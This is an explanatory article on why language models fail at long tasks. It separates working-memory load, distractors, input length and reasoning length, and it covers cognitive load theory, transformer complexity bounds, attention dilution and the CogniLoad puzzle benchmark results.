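# Working-memory load and reasoning length as separate limits on language model reliability

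## Working memory, distraction and length in a language model

Large language models, which are programs that continue text, are increasingly used for jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. They fail more often on long jobs than on short ones, but a long job can be demanding in several ways. It may require the model to keep track of many changing facts at once. It may contain a few useful lines among many useless ones, or simply a lot to read. Or it may consist of many steps in a row, where a mistake in one spoils the rest. These demands usually occur together, but they have different remedies, so it matters which one caused a given failure.

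### How a model reads and writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each forward pass, the model processes the text so far and produces the next token, which is added to the text before the next pass. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process in one call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces its growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to a million, and *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists a window of 10 million for Meta's 2025 model Llama 4 Scout. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), a window of 16,000 to 50,000 tokens can hold an elaborate work of literature.

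A model can write out its reasoning before answering. This text is its chain of thought, and the tokens that many current models use for it before the reply are called thinking tokens. Test-time compute is all the computation used while answering, mostly for a longer chain of thought or several attempts at the same question. An output budget limits how many tokens a model may write, and a tight limit can look like a lack of ability. In *WMIP*, a test of running totals, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first allowed each model 16 tokens per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the limit every time and scored 0 out of 60. With 512 tokens, and credit for the last number it wrote, it got all 60 right.

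An agent is a model that software calls in a loop. The software carries out the action the model's output specifies, such as a file search or a test run, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The context keeps growing unless something trims it.

### Working memory and cognitive load in people

In psychology, working memory is the small store in which a person holds information while using it, as when keeping score in one's head. The best-known account dates from 1974, when Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people hold irrelevant items in short-term memory while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists. A full load impaired performance moderately and a light one little or not at all, as Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*. If short-term memory were the whole of working memory, performance should have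 collapsed under a full load. Baddeley and Hitch therefore proposed a speech-based store, which a person refreshes by silent repetition, and a "central executive" that directs attention. A store for visual and spatial material was added soon after.

Researchers still dispute how much people can hold in working memory. In 1956, George Miller put the figure at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that means something to the person. The digits 911 007 101 123 make four chunks for someone who recognizes them. Capacity also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, close to six for concrete words and only one or two for shaded cubes. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recall about three chunks when experimenters block silent repetition.

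In the 1980s the education researcher John Sweller built cognitive load theory, a theory of teaching, on these limits. It starts from the number of elements that a learner has to process together because they interact. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, contrast two kinds of hard task. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is hard because there are many of them, but each can be learned alone. Solving 3x = 9 involves far less material, yet a beginner has to hold about 15 interacting symbols in mind to follow the solution. The count is much lower for someone who knows algebra, because they retrieve familiar patterns from long-term memory as single elements.

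The theory distinguishes three loads. Intrinsic load comes from the interacting elements of the subject, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how a teacher presents the subject. The definition of germane load has changed. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors treated it as a third amount that replaced extraneous load when teaching improved. This implied that better teaching would leave the total load unchanged, but numerous studies found that the total fell, as *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) explains. Since 2010 Sweller has used the term for the working-memory resources that a learner devotes to intrinsic load, so germane load no longer adds to the total.

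### Four quantities in one small problem

In one short problem from Hou and colleagues, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2, then 3 more. The task is to find how many points Leo has at the end, which is 12. Keeping values correct through a series of updates like this is called state tracking, and four separate factors can make it harder.

Working-memory load is the number of interacting facts that must be current at the same moment for the next step to be correct. In this problem the load is one, because the solver only needs to track Leo's total. If the last two updates said "the leader" instead of "Leo", the problem would still have three updates in almost the same words, but the solver would need all three totals at every update. After Carol's gift, Leo has 17 points and James has 18, so James loses 2 and drops to 16. Leo is then the leader,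 so he loses 3, and the answer is 14. A solver who forgot to lower James's total would take the 3 points from James and answer 17.

Distractor density is the share of the input that does not affect the answer. One way to raise it alone is to shorten the three updates in the original problem to bare notation and use the saved words to describe the weather. The prompt stays the same length, and Leo's score still takes three steps to work out.

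An experimenter can change only the input length, the number of tokens the model has to read, by making the updates and the irrelevant part wordier in the same proportion while keeping the sum the same.

Reasoning length is the number of dependent steps, each of which uses the result of an earlier one. An instruction to apply the list four times instead of once increases the number of updates from 3 to 12 but adds only a word or two. A sharp solver would notice that Leo loses 3 points each round and multiply that by four. A rule about "the leader" prevents this shortcut because each update then depends on the totals after the previous one. Reasoning length is a property of the task and can differ widely from trace length, which is the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning. One model may work through 12 updates in 12 short lines, while another may write two thousand tokens.

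Separating these factors takes some care even in an example this small. The "leader" version makes James's previously irrelevant opening score relevant, which slightly lowers the distractor density, and it adds a comparison to each step. A strict tester would have to compensate for both changes.

### Why a longer task does not name its own difficulty

A real task gets longer because the game goes on, not through these artificial changes. Suppose the game runs to *N* updates of about *t* tokens each, and a share *s* of the updates concerns Leo. Under the original rules, the input length is roughly *tN*, the reasoning length is *sN* and the distractor density is about 1 − *s*. If *N* grows while *s* and *t* stay constant, reading and reasoning increase in proportion, and no analysis of the scores can show which of the two lowered them. Raising *s* while holding *N* fixed doesn't isolate reasoning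 length either, because it adds steps and removes distractors at the same time. Working-memory load may also rise, since new players can join or a new rule can make one player's score depend on another's.

*WMIP* tested 18 models that had to answer almost at once, under an output cap that left little room for written steps. Their pooled accuracy fell from 44.4% on problems with 3 updates to 0.8% on problems with 100. The cap explains only a little of this drop, because 326 of the 360 answers at 100 updates were a single, properly formatted, wrong number. But the prompts also became far longer, and the typical number of updates to the person asked about rose from 2 to about 45. Hou and colleagues warn that the accuracy curve does not isolate the effect of adding updates.

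Larger benchmarks have the same problem. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) review earlier ones in their paper on *CogniLoad*, a puzzle test with separate settings modeled on Sweller's three loads. LongBench and L-Eval, two collections of long-document tasks, vary the length of the text without controlling how much reasoning it requires. BABILong combines multi-step reasoning with a fixed proportion of distractors. A falling score on any of these benchmarks is informative, but it fits several explanations equally well.

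### Why a context window is not a working memory

The context window limits how much text a language model can read, but a model with a million-token window can't necessarily hold a million tokens in working memory. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes this hard limit from an "effective" window, the length past which reasoning suffers, and says the effective window is often far smaller.

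The clearest evidence comes from *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which gave models a stream of entries in 46 categories, such as "landform: valley" and later "landform: dune", and asked for the latest entry in each. The task required no calculation, and the prompt stated every answer explicitly. As the number of entries per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly logarithmically. All but one of the mid-sized models fell from perfect scores to zero, while the largest models of the time kept relatively high accuracy. The wrong answers were mostly older entries that later ones had replaced. Accuracy also fell in a control experiment that held input length constant. Models with more parameters tended to be better at resisting interference from older entries, but context window size had no significant effect.

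The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the scores will have changed since, but the distinction doesn't depend on the scores. A model can return the wrong value even when the right one is in its context window, and a larger window doesn't by itself prevent this.

Wang and Sun's further claim that the limit is a working-memory bottleneck is less well supported. The 46 categories did not interact, and their number stayed the same throughout the main experiment, while the share of outdated entries grew from two thirds of the stream to 99.75%. In the terms defined above, distractor density rose, and the distractors looked exactly like answers. Working-memory load in the stricter sense, where several current values jointly decide the next step, needs a separate test.

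### Where the human comparison stops

The comparison with people is useful up to a point. Chen and colleagues note that people reduce their load by writing some of the interacting elements on paper, and written steps help models in much the same way. In Hou and colleagues' tests, pooled accuracy on problems with 3 to 7 updates rose from 31.7% to 88.0% when they allowed 512 tokens, asked for written steps and scored the last number. About two thirds of the gain came with the changed instructions, and the rest came with the higher token limit and looser scoring. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use cognitive load theory to design teams of cooperating models, but they call it a design analogy and make no claim about mechanism.

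A person doing mental arithmetic can no longer see the numbers, whereas a model has access to them throughout its answer because the prompt stays in its context. A correct total therefore does not show whether the model maintained a running value or recomputed the sum from the updates in the prompt. For this reason, Hou and colleagues decline to equate their test with human memory-span tasks.

A person can pick a number and keep it secret. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 could do the same. Each model was told to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate runs, it was then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each. If a model holds one number, its ten probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1. For seven of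 the models, they added up to 0. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, which a number held in mind cannot explain. These results suggest that the models were not keeping a value anywhere if they had not written it down. This matters little for tasks that put every needed fact in the prompt.

Germane load also fits language models poorly. It concerns building knowledge in long-term memory, and a model's parameters do not change while it answers a question. Kaiser and colleagues therefore offer the length of their puzzles only as a proxy for germane load.

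The human estimates of working-memory capacity also don't carry over to models. The estimate of three to five chunks is for people handling unfamiliar material, and what counts as one chunk depends on what the person already knows. Nobody has a comparable unit for a model. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models matched or beat human norms on span tasks, which involve holding a list and repeating it. But in their own test, with almost no room to write, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved all 90 single additions and subtractions and missed 21 of 60 problems that combined three to seven of these operations.

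## Why transformers can have separate limits on memory and on steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token of the input through the same fixed stack of layers. The stack can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before the model has to produce a token. There also seems to be a limit on how much information can move from one part of the text to another at once. As irrelevant tokens accumulate, the relevant ones may receive less attention weight. A task can run into any one of these limits without the others.

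### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two stages. The attention stage adds to each vector a weighted average of information from other positions, and the feed-forward stage transforms each vector separately. In models that generate text, attention at each position uses information only from that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

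Within a layer, all positions update at the same time, and a layer's results are available only to the layers above it. A calculation in which each result depends on the previous one therefore needs a higher layer for each step. Suppose a prompt describes five different cups in a row and lists swaps: first and third, then second and fifth, and so on. If the model worked out each new arrangement from the previous one, each swap would take one layer, and a model with 80 layers could track at most 80 swaps.

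A network can work faster by merging neighboring swaps in pairs, all at once, so that each pair becomes one rearrangement. It then merges those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number left, so a thousand swaps become a single rearrangement in 10 rounds, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed.

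Leo's total in the problem from Hou and colleagues is even easier to compute. It is his starting score plus his gains and losses in any order, so a network can add them all at once. This doesn't work for swaps, because their order matters.

### Why rearrangements are the hard case

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs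 are 1.

In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, provided it stores its numbers with a realistic precision (a number of bits proportional to log *n* for an input of *n* tokens). The proof translates each part of a layer into a small circuit, using the majority gates for the averaging in attention. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is.

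The cup problem, with arbitrary rearrangements of the five cups, probably lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. It belongs to NC<sup>1</sup>, a class whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, like the rounds of merging above. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) restates David Barrington's 1989 theorem, which makes the cup problem "complete" for NC<sup>1</sup>, meaning that a constant-depth circuit family for the cups would yield one for every other problem in the class.

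Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so the result is conditional. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, we don't even know whether TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

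### How writing adds steps

A chain of thought lets a model take more sequential steps than its fixed stack of layers allows in one pass. Each pass starts again at the bottom layer, and the model can read the intermediate results it has already written. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap. To write each new arrangement, it only has to find the latest one and the next swap, then apply the swap. A hundred swaps take a hundred short written steps, and no pass has to handle more than one swap.

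How much computational power a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize them. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model can still solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. A chain whose length is proportional to the input length lets a transformer do any computation that takes linear time, but none that requires more than quadratic time. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these results assume an idealized form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

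Layers and written tokens can substitute for each other. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a family of questions that a transformer can answer either with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the question's size *n*, or with a fixed number of layers and a chain of thought of *n* tokens. The first way adds far fewer layers than the second adds tokens, but a model's builders have to choose the number of layers before training, whereas the model can extend its chain of thought for each question.

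These constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough, but a shorter one might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for a range of algorithmic problems that are tight up to logarithmic factors. The proofs cover transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions, which is simpler than the attention in real models.

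### How much information can cross the input

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit besides depth: models fail on some tasks because too little information can pass accurately between positions. The paper formalizes this limit as the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

Suppose the input is cut in two at an arbitrary point. One person reads the first part and writes a note of at most *a* bits. This person cannot see the second part, just as a position in a transformer cannot draw on later ones. Another person reads the second part and the note, and may also look up at most *b* tokens from the first part, judging each token separately. This person then gives the answer. Both have unlimited computing power, but their method has to work wherever the cut falls. A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* suffice for inputs of any length,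 and BAPO-hard otherwise.

Finding the item at a given position in a list is easy. The second person needs no note and one lookup.

Graph reachability asks whether a route leads from one place to another, given a list of one-way links between places. It is hard because the person writing the note does not know which places the question will name or which links are still to come, so they cannot tell what to leave out. The proof uses a counting argument. A note of *a* bits can take only 2<sup>*a*</sup> forms, so among more than 2<sup>*a*</sup> versions of the first part, at least two must produce the same note. Schnabel and colleagues construct versions that also share a set of decoy links, which use up all the lookups. They then choose a second part that makes the correct answer "yes" for one version and "no" for the other. The second person sees the same evidence in both cases, so they must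 get one wrong. For a graph with *m* links, *a* and *b* cannot both grow more slowly than the cube root of *m*.

Limits on bandwidth and limits on depth make different problems hard. Deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros takes a single majority gate, so it is easy for a constant-depth circuit. But it is BAPO-hard, because the note has to include a count, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The cup problem is the standard hard case for depth, but with five cups it is BAPO-easy, by a theorem of Schnabel and colleagues on processes with a fixed number of states. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a 7-bit note can record the current one, however many swaps came before. The note has to grow as cups are added, to 22 bits for ten cups and 62 for twenty.

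Schnabel and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, without allowing them a chain of thought. They generated 100 examples of each problem at each size. Most models did well on the easy problems at every size, but on the hard ones accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at size 200 even the large models did no better than guessing. The easy inputs grew longer too, so the amount of text cannot explain the gap by itself. More realistic tasks gave a similar result. Models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

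The theory fits these results only loosely. The count for a list of 200 digits fits into 8 bits, just one bit more than the five cups need. If limited bandwidth explains the failures at that size, the bandwidth must be tiny. The models may instead never have learned to count in this way. Schnabel and colleagues infer the limit from the models' mistakes and say they do not know its root cause.

### How many written tokens the hard problems need

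A chain of thought also relieves this limit. Schnabel and colleagues prove that written steps can break any solvable problem into pieces that each need only a 2-bit note and three lookups, although the number of steps may be impractically large. In their tests, a chain of thought capped at about 250 words helped only modestly. OpenAI's o3, which had no such cap, did extremely well on the hard problems, and some of its reasoning traces ran to more than 10,000 tokens.

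*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the length of such a chain. For a BAPO with fixed bandwidth, majority and reachability both need a number of written tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. So does a matching task, which is to decide whether any two earlier numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number. No prompt or compressed style of reasoning can avoid this linear growth. Each new token also attends to the whole context, so doubling the input at least quadruples the computation.

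Pointer chasing requires fewer written tokens than the majority problem. Each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow the pointers for a certain number of steps. This task is also BAPO-hard in a single pass, but the necessary trace length grows with the reasoning length, which is the number of pointers to follow, and does not depend on the length of the list. In the majority problem, the necessary trace length grows with the input length.

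Current models behave roughly as the proofs suggest. On the three problems with linear bounds, GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew about linearly with the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and performance fell substantially under a tight reasoning budget. Both models often wrote far more than the minimum, so their chains could still be shortened by a constant factor.

BAPO is an idealization, and it makes problems far too easy in one case. If the input appears twice in a row, one of the two people always sees a complete copy, so a one-bit note is enough to solve any problem. For their estimates of how many tokens suffice, Tomlinson and colleagues ruled this out by requiring that the note itself be computable under the same limits. The three lower bounds hold with or without this requirement.

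### How attention spreads thin

Even a single lookup can become unreliable in a long input. Attention gives every available position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all positions. Suppose one relevant token has a score that is higher by *D* than the scores of *n* equally irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

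*e*<sup>*D*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*D*</sup> + *n*).

With an advantage of *D* = 8, the relevant token gets about 0.75 of the attention weight among 1,000 distractors, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000. To keep the weight at 0.75, *D* has to grow by about 2.3 each time the number of distractors increases tenfold. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) lists this "softmax crowding" among the reasons models use much less context than their nominal window size.

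The formula also separates the effects of distractor density and input length. Ten relevant tokens among 10,000 distractors together get 0.75 of the weight, the same as one among 1,000. Lengthening the input at the same density therefore doesn't change the total weight on relevant tokens. But each relevant token now gets only 0.075, which matters if the answer depends on a particular one.

Some distractors do more harm than others, which the formula does not account for. A distractor that scores as high as the right token takes as much weight as 2,981 ordinary ones. Outdated values of the same variable are likely to score this high, while filler about the weather might score so low that thousands of words of it hardly matter.

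The calculation also covers only one attention operation. A real model has many in every layer, and later layers can strengthen a weak signal. Training can increase *D*, and some designs restrict attention to a subset of positions. A weight of 0.23 does not mean a 23% chance of a correct answer. A small weight may be enough if the distractors' contributions largely cancel out, but even a large weight may not be enough if they all favor the same wrong answer. So the formula gives a reason to expect trouble with long inputs, but it does not predict how often a model will make errors.

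### Does a model keep a running value or recompute it?

A trained model could track a changing value by carrying it forward from update to update, by merging neighboring updates in rounds, or by gathering all the relevant updates only after the question appears. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these methods apart.

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a value such as Leo's current score from the model's internal vectors. If the probe can read the correct score after each update, the model may be keeping a running total. But the score could be present in the vectors without affecting the answer, so researchers also use interventions, in which they overwrite the vector and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Hou and colleagues say that probes and interventions can distinguish between state-tracking algorithms, citing Li and colleagues (2025)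 and Tang and colleagues (2026).

There is some reason to doubt that models work strictly step by step. Schnabel and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who argue that transformers learn shortcuts, methods that need fewer layers than there are steps, when they simulate finite-state automata. These are machines that move between a fixed set of states, as the five cups do. Such shortcuts would be expected if carrying a value forward takes a layer per update. This work does not establish how a large commercial model handles an ordinary story or a file of code.

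Evidence from the models' answers alone is weaker. Hou and colleagues also asked their 18 models for a player's score after its first, second or third change, again without written steps. Average accuracy was 53%, 36% and 30%, respectively. Keeping a running total that accumulates errors would produce this decline, but so would recomputing from the start, because later scores take more additions. When the question was about the second score, 47 of the wrong answers gave the first score and 19 gave the final one. Some of the errors may therefore have come from stopping at the wrong update, which could happen with either method.

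### Do worst-case theorems matter for trained models?

The circuit results describe the hardest inputs at unlimited lengths. They don't predict how often a particular model gets 50 swaps right, which is what users care about. Merging in pairs handles 50 swaps in six rounds, and a large model has many more layers than that, so its fixed depth alone doesn't explain a failure on 50 swaps.

The objection is weaker where it assumes that only rare, specially constructed inputs are hard. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers lists of rearrangements of five objects, each of which an even number of swaps can produce. It assumes that constant-depth circuits fail on at least one input at every sufficiently large length, and derives a limit on how often they can succeed on random inputs. Random lists are hard here because a difficult list can be converted into a random one by inserting a random rearrangement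 and its reversal between each pair of neighboring steps, then merging them into the steps on either side. A circuit that did well on random lists could therefore solve the difficult ones too. This answers the worst-case part of the objection for one problem, but the result still concerns very long inputs.

Models mostly fail well before they reach the theoretical limits. Adding up Leo's gains and losses is within TC<sup>0</sup>, but without written steps, the models that Hou and colleagues tested almost never got the total right after 100 updates. Amiri and colleagues also cite evidence that transformers need written steps for many problems inside TC<sup>0</sup>, such as multiplication and parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones).

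Parity shows why a network that could solve a problem may not learn to. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a slightly wrong rule does no better than guessing and gives training little to improve on. Hahn and Rofin, cited by Schnabel and colleagues, found that transformers can represent parity but struggle to learn a solution that works on longer lists.

Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, error rates have to be measured in experiments, and the theory is more useful for designing those experiments. An experimenter can add cups without adding swaps, or swaps without adding cups, and see which change causes more errors.

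## CogniLoad: a puzzle test that varies difficulty, distractors and length

CogniLoad applies the idea of changing one demand at a time to puzzles about everyday facts in plain English. Kaiser and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and in their abstract they call length "a dominant constraint" on the models they tested. Accuracy falls steeply as the puzzles get longer, but each puzzle setting changes more than one demand, so the cause of the fall is not immediately clear.

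### How the program builds a puzzle

A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people by attributes such as sock color, location or the music they last listened to, changes those attributes one statement at a time, and ends with a question about one person. Each statement gives conditions and changes instead of names, as in "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music," and applies to everyone who meets all the conditions at that moment. Attributes that a statement doesn't change stay as they were, but the model has to assume this because the rule isn't in the prompt.

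Kaiser and colleagues control the puzzles with three numbers:

- *d*, the "intrinsic difficulty," sets the number of people (at least two), the number of attributes each person has and the number of possible values per attribute, which is *d* + 1 (at least three). Each statement has from 1 to *d* conditions and from 1 to *d* changes, with every number equally likely.
- *N* is the number of statements.
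- ρ is the "needle-to-hay ratio." A needle is a statement that changes the person in the question, and a hay statement changes only other people. Despite its name, ρ is the percentage of all statements that are needles, so a ρ of 5% means a distractor density of about 95%, counted in statements.

To write a statement, the program picks a person and copies the conditions from that person's current attributes, so the statement always applies to someone. It chooses the new values at random, except that a hay statement never assigns a value that the person in the question currently has. The program then checks the result and discards, for example, any hay statement that would also change the person in the question.

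Hay statements look just like needles. A model can't dismiss one as filler until it has compared the conditions with the person's current attributes.

### A small puzzle by hand

This puzzle has *d* = 3, *N* = 4 and ρ = 50%. Brent, Anthony and the first two statements come from an example in Kaiser and colleagues' paper.

- Brent is wearing green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music.
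- Anthony is wearing purple socks and yellow gloves and last listened to disco.
- Carla is wearing yellow socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music.

What color are Brent's socks at the end?

| Statement | Does it apply to Brent? | Brent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People wearing green socks listen to electronic music. | Yes | Green socks, purple gloves, electronic |
| 2. People who last listened to classical music and are wearing purple gloves put on yellow gloves. | No, his music is now electronic | No change |
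| 3. People wearing purple gloves put on purple socks. | Yes | Purple socks, purple gloves, electronic |
| 4. People who last listened to disco put on green socks. | No | No change |

The answer is purple. The order matters because Brent initially meets both conditions of statement 2, but statement 1 changes his music first. A solver who missed statement 1 would give Brent yellow gloves, skip statement 3 and answer green.

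Anthony and Carla never enter the calculation. Whether a statement applies to Brent depends only on Brent's own attributes, so the solver has to track three values instead of nine. With *d* = 10, it is 10 values instead of 100. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a follow-up study, turn this method into a procedure and count its operations. The procedure checks every condition in every statement and carries out the changes only in needles. If statement *t* has *k<sub>t</sub>* conditions and *m<sub>t</sub>* changes, the total is

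*W* = (sum of *k<sub>t</sub>* over all statements) + (sum of *m<sub>t</sub>* over the needles).

Brent's puzzle takes five checks and two changes, so *W* = 7. A solver could skip a few checks by moving on as soon as one condition fails. On average, a statement has (*d* + 1)/2 conditions and the same number of changes, so a typical puzzle takes about *N* × (1 + ρ) × (*d* + 1)/2 operations, with ρ written as a fraction.

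CogniLoad therefore tests a limited kind of working-memory load. The solver only has to keep one person's *d* values up to date. No statement makes one person's attributes depend on another's, unlike the rule about "the leader" in Leo's game. A model might still track everyone, but its final answer wouldn't show this.

### What the models scored

Kaiser and colleagues used five values of *d*, four of *N* and seven of ρ, from 5% to 95%, for a total of 140 combinations. They tested 22 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Thirteen models with downloadable parameters attempted 100 puzzles per combination, or 14,000 each. The other nine attempted 10 per combination, or 1,400 each. The prompt and answer together could total at most 32,768 tokens. A scoring program looked for the correct value in the model's final statement about the person and counted answers that ran out of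 tokens as wrong.

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. Each column averages over the other two settings. The last row gives the accuracy of random guessing among the possible values.

| Model | *N* = 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | *d* = 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 76 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 89 | 82 |
| o3 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 80 |
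| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 82 | 21 | 95 | 74 | 72 | 69 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97 | 87 | 56 | 27 | 88 | 78 | 67 | 55 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 55 | 38 | 26 | 76 | 61 | 48 | 38 | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 33 | 28 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| Guessing | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 13 | 9–10 |

Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% accuracy at 250 statements, and most models lost the most accuracy between 20 and 50 statements. At *d* = 5, 12 of the 22 models scored below 50%. Accuracy did not always fall as *d* increased, since QwQ-32B scored 62% at *d* = 1 and 69% at *d* = 3.

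Most errors were wrong values stated in the requested format. At *N* = 250, these made up 2,541 of Qwen3-32B's 2,590 errors. Some small models also failed in other ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave no value for 605 of its 3,500 longest puzzles, often because it answered that the puzzle was unsolvable.

### Lucky guesses and errors that disappear

Qwen3-1.7B's scores are close to guessing in every column except *N* = 20. Its accuracy falls from 33% to 11% as *d* rises, but the accuracy expected from guessing falls slightly more, from 33% to 9–10%, so the drop is very little evidence of how difficulty affects the model.

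Guessing matters for better models too. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B got 27% and 26% of the longest puzzles right. If they picked a value at random whenever they couldn't work out the answer, each worked out fewer than one in ten of these puzzles.

A solver can also make a mistake and still answer correctly. Suppose Brent's puzzle had a fifth statement, under which people who last listened to electronic music put on yellow socks. A solver who overlooked statement 3 would have the wrong sock color after statement 4 but would still answer yellow. Later statements should often correct errors this way, because a needle changes any given attribute with probability (*d* + 1)/(2*d*), which is at least 55%, so the final value usually comes from one of the last few needles.

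An earlier error can still affect the answer if a wrong value makes the solver apply a statement whose condition isn't met or skip one whose condition is met. But a correct answer doesn't require all *N* steps to be right, so taking the *N*th root of these scores doesn't give the accuracy per step.

### A formula for each model's limits

To compare the models, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each one's results:

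Pr(correct) = σ(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>*d*</sub>*d* + β<sub>*N*</sub> log<sub>10</sub> *N* + β<sub>ρ</sub>ρ + β<sub>ρ²</sub>ρ<sup>2</sup>).

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the sum in the brackets, known as the log-odds, into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%. The squared term lets accuracy fall and then rise as ρ increases.

A model's predicted accuracy is 50% when the sum is 0. At the average difficulty (*d* = 5.2) and ratio (ρ = 0.5), the sum for GPT-5 is about 13.2 − 5.11 log<sub>10</sub> *N*, which reaches 0 at 383 statements. The sum reaches 0 at 357 statements for o3, 153 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 105 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 54 for Qwen3-32B. The GPT-5 and o3 figures are extrapolations, because no puzzle had more than 250 statements. Their difficulty thresholds, *d* = 14.8 for GPT-5 and *d* = 19.1 for o3, are also extrapolations.

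The threshold for ρ is hard to interpret. Kaiser and colleagues define it as the smallest share of relevant statements at which a model reaches 50%. But a curve with a dip can cross 50% twice, or only on the way down. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they list a threshold of 0.16, though the fitted formula puts the model above 50% at lower values of ρ and below 50% at higher ones.

The formula also doesn't account for correct guesses, so it predicts that accuracy approaches zero on long puzzles, while real scores level off near 19%. As a result, weak models can seem to tolerate length well. The coefficient for length is −0.46 for Qwen3-1.7B and −5.11 for GPT-5, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy had almost no room to fall.

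### Why accuracy dips at middling ratios

Most models were least accurate when 25% to 50% of the statements were needles (relevant statements) rather than distractors. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% at the lowest share of needles to 89% in the middle, then rose to 91% at the highest. For a few models, accuracy fell and did not recover, as with EXAONE-Deep-32B, which dropped from 47% to 32%. The dip was clearest in short puzzles and deepened with *d*. At 250 statements, most curves were flat or rose slightly.

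With *N* fixed, a higher ratio means fewer distractors but more relevant updates. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that the dip reflects a tradeoff between the two, since a model has to find a few relevant statements at low ratios and process many at high ratios. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If both sources of error changed linearly with the ratio, their sum would too, and performance would not be worst in the middle.

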